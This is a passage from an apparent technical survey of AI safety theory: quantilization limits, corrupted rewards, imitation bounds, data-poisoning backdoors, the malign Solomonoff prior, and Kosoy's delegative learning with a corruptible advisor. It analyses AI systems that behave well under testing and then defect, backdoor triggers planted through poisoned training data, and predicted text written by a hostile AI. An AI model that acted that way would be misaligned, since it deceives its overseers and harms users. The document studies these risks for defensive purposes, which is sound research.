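| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 10 bits | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 20 bits | 1 | 100% |

Each halving of *q* can double the share of malign actions in the top fraction that the quantilizer samples from. At *q* = 10⁻⁶, malign actions can fill that whole fraction, so the bound no longer limits how often the quantilizer picks one.

How close a real system comes to these worst cases depends on where the malign actions rank. If they ranked no better than other actions, their share would stay at one in a million after selection. If they all ranked below the cut-off, the quantilizer would never take one. But an adversary gains nothing from an action the system never picks, so an adversary who can predict U has a reason to make malign actions look useful. For example, a trading strategy that earns excellent returns and also gives an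 outsider control of the account would rank very high.

Even without an adversary, overrated actions collect at the top of the ranking, because an action that U overrates will rank above an equally good action that U scores correctly. Testing with a mild setting may miss the problem. *Embedded Agency* points out that adversaries won't want to start manipulating until testing is over, and that adversaries produced by the system's own optimisation won't appear until the optimisation is powerful enough. In our example, a developer who tried 1,000 decisions at *q* = 0.1 would have at least a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

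A developer who keeps *q* large as a safeguard gets a system that performs little better than the people it imitates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that limiting the amount of optimisation would significantly reduce performance, and that the added safety would probably not justify the loss.

Long tasks increase the risk. Quantilization can still multiply expected harm by at most 1/*q* if the harms of separate decisions add up, but if harm comes from a combination of decisions, the factors multiply. Three decisions at *q* = 10⁻³ can make a particular combination a billion times likelier. The developer could instead rank whole plans and quantilize once, so that no plan becomes more than 1,000 times likelier. But about 0.1 per cent of plans with 1,000 human-like actions contain a malign one, and those plans could fill almost the entire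 top thousandth. A malign action would then be almost certain, and likelier than with separate decisions. MIRI's announcement also lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

### Corrupt rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analysed what happens when the ranking is wrong. In their model, a corrupt reward Markov decision process, an agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the two differ in corrupt states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. They measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

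If corruption is unlimited, no agent can reliably do well. For any world, Everitt and colleagues construct a second one in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption differs so that the agent observes exactly the same things. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, and any behavior that gets high true reward in one gets low true reward in the other.

They therefore assume a limit on the number of corrupt states. Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose almost all the true reward available, because the few corrupt states can be the ones it prefers. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it cannot learn which states are corrupt.

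Their quantilizing agent first visits every state. It then chooses one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. The analysis assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, that it can remain wherever it likes, and that good states are plentiful: for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. If a fraction ε of the states is corrupt, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √ε, and the average regret per step is at most

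1 − (1 − √ε)²

With 0.1 per cent of states corrupt, this is about 0.06, whereas the other two agents can have a regret close to 1.

For one corrupt state in a million, the threshold is 0.999 and the regret is at most 0.002. This threshold admits at least a thousandth of the states, so the formula gives the same degree of selection as our example with *q* = 10⁻³. It looks much safer here because the agent chooses once and stays put, so it takes the one-in-a-thousand risk only once, and because the loss from a corrupt state is at most 1, no more than the loss from staying in a worthless state. If the loss from a corrupt state were L times as large, the same calculation would put the best fraction to select from at √(εL). That is the top tenth for L = 10,000 and the whole distribution for L = 1,000,000, where no selection is worth the risk.

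Everitt and colleagues also tested quantilization on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard learning agent earned an average true reward of 0.009, while quantilizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one good tile, the quantilizer that used the formula's threshold earned 0.05, and the best of the three thresholds earned 0.38. The protection depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones, and a hard problem may have very few good solutions.

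Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In every game they beat the agents that maximised a flawed score, but a quantilizer clearly improved on plain imitation in only one. Carey notes that such experiments have a further source of error because the quantilizers learn from samples of the base distribution and have no access to the distribution itself.

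### A base distribution learned from people

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. Nobody can write down the probability of everything a person might do, so developers would probably train a model to imitate people and use it as the base distribution. The 1/*q* bound then limits harm relative to the model, not to the people it imitates. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 10⁻³ might take that action once in a thousand decisions, which exceeds any multiple of the person's rate because that rate is zero.

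Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied a closely related safeguard that is standard for language models. Developers first train a model to predict human text. They then use reinforcement learning to make its outputs score better, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in Kosoy's learning-theoretic work. For a new policy π and a base β, it is

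KL(π‖β) = Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/β(*a*))

The KL divergence of a new policy from its base is the natural logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes an action than the base does, averaged over the new policy's actions. For a *q*-quantilizer, this divergence is at most ln(1/*q*), or 6.9 nats for *q* = 10⁻³.

Limiting an optimiser's average divergence from the base distribution is weaker than limiting how much it can raise the probability of each action. With an average limit of 10 nats, an optimiser could take an action that has a one-in-a-million base probability about 76 per cent of the time. A quantilizer that applies the same limit to every action (*q* = e^−10) would take it at most 2.2 per cent of the time.

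In both methods, a policy close to the imitator isn't necessarily close to the human. Training makes KL(human‖imitator) small, which mainly penalises the imitator for missing things that people do. Giving one millionth of its probability to something people never do adds only about a millionth of a nat to this divergence, but the optimiser can then select that behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator must leave such openings. Their imitator is Bayesian, and considers every computable hypothesis about how the human behaves, with more weight on hypotheses that short programs can express. For each hypothesis there is a twin that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, and near-perfect maximisation of the reward afterwards. Data from before the event cannot separate the two. The twin's only handicap is that its program is longer by some number of bits,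 Δ, which costs it a factor of 2^Δ in weight. If Δ were 20, the imitator would put a weight of about one in a million on a switch that the real human would never make. (These twins are relatives of malign hypotheses, though they need not be agents.)

The result holds no matter how safe the human is or how much data the imitator has. With more experience, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, which raises Δ. But Cohen and colleagues show that Δ grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

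In practice, Δ would probably be far larger than 20. One decision at *q* = 10⁻³ supplies only 10 bits of selection, so a switch that requires hundreds of bits would remain very unlikely. But a thousand decisions together supply up to 10,000 bits, and a system that could spread the switch over many small steps might complete it. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence, not divergence per token.

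Their experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to earn reward when the student's replies had a positive tone, with a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the teacher learned to get empty replies by saying nothing. With the 20-nat budget, it used most of the nats this required at the start, and staying silent after that used few more. With the 10-nat budget, it learned to stay silent only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat one in 89 per cent of cases.

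A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the model of them. They acknowledge that today's models are too weak to test the theorem directly. Silence happened to be simple here, whereas the theorem concerns strategies that are simple because they maximise reward.

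They propose a "pessimistic" imitator instead. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and asks a human for help with whatever probability is left over. If the true description of the human is among the plausible hypotheses, which it is with high probability under their assumptions, the imitator never makes an action likelier than the human does. A quantilizer built on it would then satisfy

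Q(*a*) ≤ imitator(*a*)/*q* ≤ human(*a*)/*q*

and the original bound would apply to the human again. The chance of asking for help falls toward zero over time. But nobody knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a group of ordinary models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

The pessimistic imitator limits imitation errors but doesn't protect against a corrupt human. Cohen and colleagues assume that the human can be trusted to avoid the particular outcomes at stake. If the human takes a malign action one time in a million, a perfect imitator will too, and the quantilizer can still select for it.

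### Planted data

A model trained on public text may also learn from documents that someone planted. Souly and colleagues used planted documents to give models a backdoor, which made them produce gibberish only when a certain trigger was present. For every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

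That is close to our one-in-a-million source, but the effect on a quantilizer is quite different, because the probability of bad behaviour can be much higher than the share of bad data. In a second experiment, which trained a model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, the backdoor worked almost every time. Suppose a base model has a malign backdoor this reliable, and its trigger appears in one situation in a million. Averaged over all situations, the base takes a malign action only about once in a million times. When the trigger is present, however, nearly all of the base distribution is malign, and even *q* = 1 gives no protection. The bound still holds, but the base cost it multiplies is already enormous. An adversary who controls when the trigger appears can make such situations common.

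Gibberish is easy to learn, and other behaviours may take more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) examined backdoors that make AI agents secretly misuse software tools, planted during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but left open whether one would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown that a backdoor can survive such training and was stronger in larger models in their tests.

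One possible repair is to build the base from several models, so that a backdoor in one cannot determine the outcome. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* gives an algorithm that, in each round, picks one of *k* models at random and draws an output from it. The algorithm accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all *k*. If it accepts nothing after a set number of rounds, it abstains. Suppose *s* = 2 and one of three models is backdoored so that it always produces a malign action, to which the other two each assign a probability of one in a billion. The action then has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being drawn and accepted in each round.

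*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that the method's security drops sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes identifying those models and excluding them from the decision. Neither the original method nor this change helps if every model has the same fault. Three models trained on overlapping collections of web pages could have the same backdoor, and their agreement would then be no evidence that an action is safe.

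## Can a prior carry adversarial optimisation when the human is sound?

A model that imitates honest people uses its prior to choose between many explanations that fit their behaviour equally well. If one of the favoured explanations is an agent with its own aims, the model can act against its user even though nobody has tampered with the people or the data. Paul Christiano described this danger in a 2016 blog post about an idealised prior that no computer can run. Researchers still disagree about whether the argument holds for this idealised prior, and about how far it applies to neural networks.

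### A prior made of programs

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes Solomonoff induction as a theoretical ideal for predicting any sequence that a computable process generates. Every computer program counts as a hypothesis about the data, and shorter programs get more weight. These weights make up the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. A program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ(*p*), so each extra bit halves it. Let M(*x*) be the total weight of all programs whose output starts with the string *x*:

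M(*x*) = Σ 2^−ℓ(*p*)

The predicted probability that the next bit is *b* is then M(*xb*)/M(*x*).

Suppose the data so far are 01010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 17 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only ones. The shorter program has 2⁷ = 128 times the weight, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 128/129, or about 99.2 per cent. A 0 would rule out the longer program.

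A program that prints 01 a million times before switching to ones would last much longer. As with the twins in Cohen and colleagues' proof, no data before the switch can count against it, and its only disadvantage is its extra length.

If a program of *n* bits generates the data, the probabilities that Solomonoff induction gives to the bits that actually occur multiply to at least 2^−*n*. It can therefore give the true next bit a probability of one half or less at most *n* times, however long the sequence. But this bound doesn't restrict when those errors happen. A predictor that is badly wrong only a few hundred times could still do great harm if an adversary chose when.

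### How a short program could contain an adversary

Mark Xu, a co-author of the report on latent knowledge, developed Christiano's argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). It has seven steps:

1. Some very short programs simulate large universes with simple laws. (Premise)
2. In some of these universes, beings with goals evolve and gain control of much of their surroundings. (Premise)
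3. The universal prior therefore gives weight to programs whose output such beings can influence. (Inference)
4. Some of the beings realise that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make decisions. They want to influence those decisions, and can control whatever part of their world the program prints. (Premise)
5. Their best strategy is to reproduce the data those people have seen, so that their program keeps its weight while others fail, and then to predict falsely when an important decision depends on it. (Inference)
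6. Their program is about as short as the best program that predicts the data by ordinary means. (Premise)
7. They therefore control a substantial share of the prediction when it matters. (Inference)

Xu supports the first premise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way to read the output would together take about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

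The sixth premise is harder to accept, because simulating an entire universe to predict one person seems wasteful. The universal prior doesn't penalise that waste, because it counts only a program's length, not its running time. Suppose the task is to predict what a person types next. An ordinary program might simulate our universe from the beginning, then pick out one keyboard on one planet at one time, and those directions may take many bits. The beings in the other universe can find the keyboard themselves, so their program doesn't need to contain the directions.

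Xu compares this to a version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and call the command that runs it. If the awkward language had security features that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them.

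The beings can also specialise. A program's length depends on the programming language, so there are many versions of the universal prior, and the beings need to predict well only for people whose version favours them. Xu tentatively guesses that these people make up between one in a million and one in a billion of the possible users, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. Focusing on those users and decisions would increase the beings' weight there by a factor of between 10⁹ and 10¹², or 30 to 40 bits. If their program started 20 bits behind the ordinary one, with about a millionth of its weight, a gain of 30 bits would put it ahead by 1,024 to one.

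Xu argues that a program containing beings who predict well and then mislead doesn't have to specify the switch. The beings decide to mislead because it serves their goals, so the program only has to produce the beings. The program that prints 01 a million times does have to specify the switch, which makes it longer than a program that only predicts well.

### Can the beings carry out the plan?

LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 in its index *Malign Prior Arguments*. Several of the objections concern the fourth step.

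The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024) that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but those people would want quick answers and would probably favour fast programs, which rules out a program that has to run a whole universe first. Self-reference causes another problem. If the user's predictor runs the beings' program, a simulation of the user contains a slower copy of the beings, so by the time they saw the predictor read their output, that moment would already have passed in their own history.

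One commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess whom the government will trust, and exploit this, without simulating it. Nostalgebraist answered that small approximations can change a system's behaviour completely. For example, air flowing over a wing forms a very thin layer at the surface, and a model that omits this layer gets the forces on the wing wrong. Nobody has shown that the beings' approximate reasoning would be good enough for the task.

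The beings also get no feedback about which part of their world the program prints. Xu suggests that they could send the same message through many simple channels at once. This need not be a special disadvantage, because only the programs' relative length matters, and an ordinary program also has to specify an awkward rule for reading one particular camera or keyboard.

Cole Wyeth at first rejected the malign prior argument because the beings' program must also locate the user. He partly reversed this view in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), which quotes a reply from Wei Dai. Suppose both universes have the same laws, so that the cost of describing the laws cancels. The comparison is then between

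- the starting conditions of the user's universe + the location of the user, and
- the starting conditions of the beings' universe + the location of their simulation of the user.

If the beings run a trillion simulations, and each has about the same weight as the original, the simulations together outweigh it a trillion to one.

Wyeth's view changed because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under the prior, the data could have come from the middle of a star, so an ordinary program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot's sensors. The beings care only about decision-makers, so they avoid most of these extra bits.

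Wyeth still thinks the argument requires a lot of the adversaries, who need a simple universe in which life evolves early, vast computing power, and a strong wish to influence universes they will never visit. Their program also loses weight each time a pivotal moment passes without interference, although this could take many years. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

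If many groups of beings with different aims compete, their influence might cancel out, and they might not bother to try. Xu replies that a small difference in simplicity can decide the contest, since a program that is 10 bits shorter has 1,024 times the weight. Different groups may also care about different decisions. Even a hundred evenly matched groups could each intervene with a probability of 1 per cent, so that they rarely get in one another's way, and this would be worthwhile if the prize were large enough.

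These replies keep the argument from being refuted, but they don't establish its conclusion. The sixth premise compares the lengths of two programs that nobody can write, and a difference of 20 or 30 bits is enough to reverse the result.

### Does any of this apply to neural networks?

A neural network has limited size and running time, so it can't simulate a universe. The speed prior brings the ideal closer to practice by adding a penalty equal to the logarithm of a program's running time. A program that ran for 10⁶⁰ steps would lose about 200 bits, far more than the 30 to 40 bits that Xu allows for specialisation. An ordinary program that simulated our universe would lose just as many, so the prior would probably favour quick shortcuts. But Xu cites Evan Hubinger's argument that even very fast programs could be malign. A program might solve a task by searching for a neural network and then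 running it. Finding the fastest network could take longer than it saves, so the search might stop at a slower one with computation to spare for other aims.

Vanessa Kosoy thinks the speed prior does not address the attack, because the AI never has to run the simulation. In a review below Xu's post, she argues that the attack needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated directly in terms of the AI's own observations, and enough intelligence to reason about which civilisations might simulate the AI.

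David Matolcsi gives an example in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). Humanity must either fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or accept its demands, and asks an honest, superintelligent oracle which choice the president will approve of in ten years. The oracle expects war to go well. But it also reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because short simulations of an oracle at such a moment take little compute. The most likely simulators have values closer to the aliens', and would show it a disapproving president if it recommended war. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of accepting the demands.

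Matolcsi blames the question more than the oracle, because the answer is a probability, which doesn't reflect how much each case matters. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for every real one, but the real decision has a billion times the consequences of each simulated one. The real case should then count a thousand times as much as all the simulations combined. Matolcsi also doubts the argument will matter in practice any time soon, and notes that truthful oracles are hard to build for more ordinary reasons.

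Christiano's version of the argument for neural networks does not depend on other universes. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that training looks for a certain kind of simple fit to the data, and that a learned optimiser may provide one. The optimiser predicts well while training can still correct it, and may stop doing so once it expects no further penalty. This version is easier to take seriously because it has fewer premises, but it still assumes that training would find such an optimiser before finding a model that simply predicts.

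To deal with this, Christiano proposed "learning the prior", or imitative generalisation, which replaces the network's prior with people's. Developers search for written background assumptions that people find plausible and that help them predict known data. People, or models that imitate them, then apply these assumptions to new questions. This moves the problem back to the human source, because a strong search for text that people find plausible could find text that manipulates them.

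### Honest demonstrations and a dishonest imitator

Imitating a human is a prediction task, so all of this applies to a system that learns only from honest people. Suppose one hypothesis describes the person, and another is an agent that has so far predicted the person equally well. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data under the agent / probability of the data under the honest hypothesis)

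If both predict the demonstrations equally well, the ratio on the right is 1, so an agent that starts with odds of one in a million still has those odds after a billion honest demonstrations.

The agent may even gain from them. No realistic model of a person is perfect, so a clever agent might predict the demonstrations slightly better than the best honest hypothesis available. If it gave each demonstration a probability just 1 per cent higher, it would catch up after about 1,400 demonstrations:

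ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01) ≈ 1,388

More careful demonstrators would not prevent this, because nothing is wrong with the demonstrations. Developers would need to compare the hypotheses, for example by asking the person whenever the hypotheses disagree, as Kosoy's delegating agents do.

In iterated amplification, the same imitator may answer at millions of places in the tree. A committee of three copies doesn't help if all three contain the same agent and it recognises the same opportunity. A human who is hard to attack doesn't help either, because the agent never has to persuade the human of anything.

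### When the predicted author is a hostile AI

A predictor can also produce hostile text without a malign hypothesis or any error. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) discusses this problem, treating language models as predictors that users steer by describing the text they want. A user might ask for a paper that solves the alignment problem, dated 2040 and signed by a trusted researcher. If the model assigns a high probability to a hostile AI writing such papers by 2040, perhaps under a human's name, the most accurate prediction is the paper that AI would write.

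Asking for better work increases the risk. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand that a hostile AI wrote a paper with this date and signature. The user then adds that the paper contains a brilliant result, which a hostile AI is a thousand times more likely to achieve than a human. The odds that a hostile AI wrote the paper rise from 1:999 to about even. The request selects for the hostile author by about 10 bits, although the user wanted only a good paper.

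More accurate training doesn't solve this, because the prediction is already accurate. The model also can't check with the researcher, because the researcher of 2040 doesn't exist yet. Hubinger and colleagues recommend describing situations in which a human is the likely author, and think this can safely elicit abilities at or slightly above the human level. The safeguard weakens as users ask for work beyond what any human could do, which is the work they would most want help with.

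Distillation, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, largely avoids the problem because the model learns from answers that a human and their assistants give now. The problem would return if developers replaced those answers with a language model's guess at what a wise person would say after a thousand years of thought.

### What the four proposals say about it

The 2018 paper on iterated amplification doesn't mention agents in the prior or predicted text from a hostile AI. Christiano's essays on security amplification discuss the danger of agents in the prior but treat it as a problem the method can't fix.

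*AI safety via debate* considers a debater that suddenly defects, but doesn't trace the defection to the debater's prior. Buhl and colleagues come closer when they worry that the model imitating the human judges might scheme. Neither discusses a judge model that predicts a verdict written by a hostile AI.

In the report on latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues worry about which reporter training will select, even when every label is correct. But the human simulator at the centre of the report repeats people's mistakes and has no aims of its own. The report comes closest to the problem of hostile authorship in its plan to predict the choices of a long chain of future people. Christiano and colleagues consider how someone might manipulate those people, and they rely on an honest reporter to reveal what has happened to them. That defence works only if the problem of eliciting latent knowledge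 has already been solved.

Taylor's 2015 proposal for quantilization predates Christiano's post and takes the base distribution as given. Cohen and colleagues' later proof about imitators does not need an agent in the prior. Neither work covers a base distribution of predicted future plans. If one in a thousand of those predicted plans came from a hostile AI, and its plans ranked highest, a quantilizer that sampled from the top thousandth would always choose one of them.

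## How do learning-theoretic proposals model an advisor who can be corrupted?

Of the five families, only the learning-theoretic proposals try to handle a corrupted human and a malign hypothesis by the same method. An agent that isn't sure an action is safe hands the decision to a human advisor, sees what the advisor does, and drops the hypotheses that predicted otherwise. Vanessa Kosoy has proved that such agents lose little value in the long run. Her later proofs assume less about the advisor, but none covers an advisor who keeps making a fatal mistake once in a million steps.

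### Mistakes that an agent cannot learn from

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019), an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so it looks roughly *h* = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy scales the discounted total so that it also lies between 0 and 1. As before, regret is how far the agent's expected total falls short of what the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, would earn. A regret bound is a proven limit on this loss in every environment the agent considers possible. If the reward reflects what people want, the bound is also a safety guarantee, because a disaster would lose more reward than the bound allows.

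Traps make such bounds impossible without outside help. A trap is a state that makes the agent lose a fixed share of the total possible reward, however much it learns afterwards. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one that pays out every time and one that breaks the machine for good. An agent that doesn't know which is which presses the left button first with some probability *p*. On average, it loses about *p* of the total if the left button is the bad one, and about 1 − *p* if the right button is, so in one of these two cases it loses at least half. The agent can't use experience to avoid this, because it can only learn which button is bad by pressing one, and that first press may break the machine.

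Most theorists avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the environment resets after each episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms built on those assumptions explore at random and eventually fall into every trap they encounter, which is unacceptable for an agent that performs surgery or flies a spaceship. The knowledge needed to avoid traps has to come from people, and much of it is too intuitive to write down as a formal prior. Kosoy proposes letting a person occasionally act in the agent's place.

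### An advisor who is nearly optimal

Kosoy's first scheme, in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), asks a lot of this person. The agent knows neither the environment nor the reward, and the advisor knows both. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, a follow-up by Kosoy from the same year, describes the advisor's behaviour with the formula

P(*a*) = P(*a**) × exp(−βL(*a*))

Here *a** is the action the advisor is most likely to take, and L(*a*) measures the advisor's reluctance to take *a*. For a sound advisor, L(*a*) is at least as large as the long-run value that *a* would destroy. The number β sets how sharply the advisor avoids such losses. The probability that a sound advisor takes an action must therefore fall exponentially as the harm it would do increases.

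Let *t* be the number of steps that the agent plans ahead. For the agent's total loss to vanish as *t* grows, the advisor must be careful enough that β grows faster than *t*^(2/3). The agent acts alone only when it expects to lose less than *t*^(−1/3)/β by doing so, and these losses add up to at most about *t*^(2/3)/β over the whole period. It also delegates about *t*^(2/3) times and loses roughly 1/β each time, which adds up to the same amount.

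For example, suppose *t* = 1,000 and β = 100, and the advisor can choose a useful action, a harmless but useless one, or a trap. The advisor needs to choose the useful action only about 10 per cent more often than the useless one, but must choose the trap with a probability of only about e^−100, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. An advisor who chooses the trap once in a million times would be careful enough, ignoring constants, only for an agent that plans about 50 steps ahead.

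A reader asked how the scheme could be safe when the advisor always has some chance of falling into a trap. Kosoy replied that this chance goes to zero as the planning horizon grows. People take more care when more is at stake, but nobody has shown that their error rate falls nearly as fast as the scheme assumes.

The same essay covers an advisor who has uncertain beliefs about the environment. The agent then approaches the best performance possible for someone with those beliefs, provided its prior treats them as well calibrated. Kosoy calls this arguably the best one can expect. The agent therefore also inherits the advisor's systematic errors. If the advisor is wrongly confident that a chemical is harmless, the agent will be too.

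### A "merely sane" advisor

Delegative reinforcement learning, which Kosoy introduced three months later and developed in the 2019 paper, lets the agent see the reward for itself. The advisor can therefore be much less skilled. Let *v*(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the advisor takes the action *a* in the state *s*. The advisor is ε-sane if, in every state,

1. *v*(*a*|*s*) > 0 only if *a* preserves the full long-run value available in *s*
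2. *v*(*a*|*s*) > ε for at least one action *a* that is optimal in the long run

An ε-sane advisor never enters a trap and has some small chance of taking the best action. If no action leads to a trap, even an advisor who picks actions at random is ε-sane.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps before drawing again. Before each action, the agent checks all remaining hypotheses and delegates to the advisor if any of them gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action. After each observation, it updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, η.

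One hypothesis about the two buttons implies that a sane advisor never presses the left one, and the other implies that a sane advisor never presses the right one. Neither button passes the check, so the agent delegates. The advisor presses the right button, which rules out the hypothesis that the right button is bad, and from then on the agent can press that button without help.

Kosoy proves that the regret is at most a constant times *h*^(−1/4), while the number of delegations grows roughly as *h*^(1/4). An agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead therefore has an upper bound on regret that is ten times lower, and makes about ten times as many requests for help. The constant increases with the number of hypotheses and as ε gets smaller.

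This bound depends on the word "never" in the first condition. Suppose that at each opportunity the advisor has a one-in-a-million chance of pulling a fatal lever. Two hypotheses with equal weight both give the advisor this chance, but the true one predicts that the lever is fatal and the other predicts that it gives the highest reward. The algorithm checks only whether the advisor's probability of pulling the lever is zero, and since it isn't, counts the lever as safe. Half of the time, the agent draws the false hypothesis and pulls the lever at the first opportunity, whereas the advisor alone would have taken about a million opportunities.

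Michael Cohen, who has worked on a similar method, raised this problem with Kosoy. He asked whether there would be any limit on the agent's chance of falling into a trap if the demonstrator fell into it with probability 10⁻⁹. The 2019 algorithm guarantees no limit in that case.

### How the agent avoids corrupt states

The setup so far assumes that the reward is reliable. In practice, an agent might tamper with the channel that carries the advisor's signals, manipulate the advisor, or replace the advisor with someone else. Kosoy calls the resulting states corrupt. Everitt and colleagues had shown that an agent with only its observed reward can't distinguish a good state from a corrupt one that looks the same. A delegating agent can also use the advisor's behavior as evidence, because a sound advisor avoids corrupt states.

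Kosoy modifies every hypothesis by replacing all the corrupt states with a single state that the agent can't leave and that always gives zero reward. She then runs the same algorithm. The house robot with the short-circuiting sensor no longer has any reason to stand in the shower, because a hypothesis in which the shower corrupts the reward now assigns zero reward to everything that follows. The robot may not know which hypothesis is right, but it can see that the advisor stays out of the shower. The algorithm now treats corruption as a kind of trap, and the regret bound still holds.

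The proof needs a set U of sound states that meets several conditions:

- The agent starts in U.
- No action that the advisor might take in U leads out of U.
- Within U, the advisor is sane.
- From every state in U, some nearly optimal action is certain to stay in U.

The hypotheses must also agree about the reward in sound states. The second condition, the important one for a human source, is that the advisor never becomes corrupt when acting alone.

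An advisor with a one-in-a-million chance per step of being corrupted will almost certainly be corrupted within ten million steps. No choice of U works for this advisor. If U excludes the corrupted state, the second condition fails. If U includes it, the advisor must still be sane there, and a corrupted advisor is not. A longer horizon normally improves the bound, but it also gives this advisor more time to become corrupted.

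Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work for the Alignment Newsletter, was at first unsure that avoiding such states was much progress. Kosoy asked whether an agent should ever explore a state in which someone had scrambled the human's brain to produce high rewards. Shah agreed that it shouldn't, but thought the main difficulty was having the right hypotheses. Kosoy expects any highly capable AI to need a rich prior that includes models of people, so modelling the advisor would require little more. Shah doubted this, because many more hypotheses describe capable behaviour than describe behaviour that is both capable and safe.

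### Advisors who fail gradually or at a low rate

Real corruption is often partial, as when someone becomes slightly too fond of a project or a little less careful each year. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* allows for this in the scheme with a nearly optimal advisor. In a corrupt state, the advisor may underestimate the harm of an action by up to δ. The theorem still holds if the advisor was sufficiently more reluctant to enter that state than ordinary losses would justify. If corruption happens early, this extra reluctance must be at least about δ*t*, the sum of all the misjudgements that could follow.

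With *t* = 1,000 and β = 100 again, an action a million times rarer than the advisor's favourite has a reluctance of 0.14. The theorem therefore covers a one-in-a-million lapse only if the later misjudgements add up to less than 14 per cent of everything the agent could achieve. At *t* = 1,000,000 and β = 10,000, that limit drops to 0.14 per cent.

Kosoy took a different approach in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017). A sane advisor has to be able to avert every catastrophe unaided, which defeats the purpose if the AI is supposed to stop something that people can't, such as another AI that is hostile. The essay therefore divides the sound states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe may strike at any time, and safe ones, where the threat is over. In dangerous states, long-run value may leak away at a rate δ, even through corruption, while the advisor is in charge. If the best policy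 takes τ steps on average to end the danger, the regret is at most a constant times

δ × τ^(1/4) × *h*^(3/4)

provided that δ is much larger than 1/*h* and τ is much smaller than *h*.

In Kosoy's example, ending the danger requires a particular plan of *n* binary digits. The advisor would recognise the complete plan but can only search for it at random, and each step carries a 1/*n*⁵ chance of catastrophe. With *n* = 30, there are about a billion plans and a catastrophe occurs about once in 24 million steps, so the advisor would almost certainly fail alone. The agent has a short list of candidate plans, and it can write one out and let the advisor decide whether to carry it out. The upper limit on the agent's chance of catastrophe shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, but only as *n*^(−1/4), so *n* must become 10,000 times larger for the limit to fall by a factor of ten.

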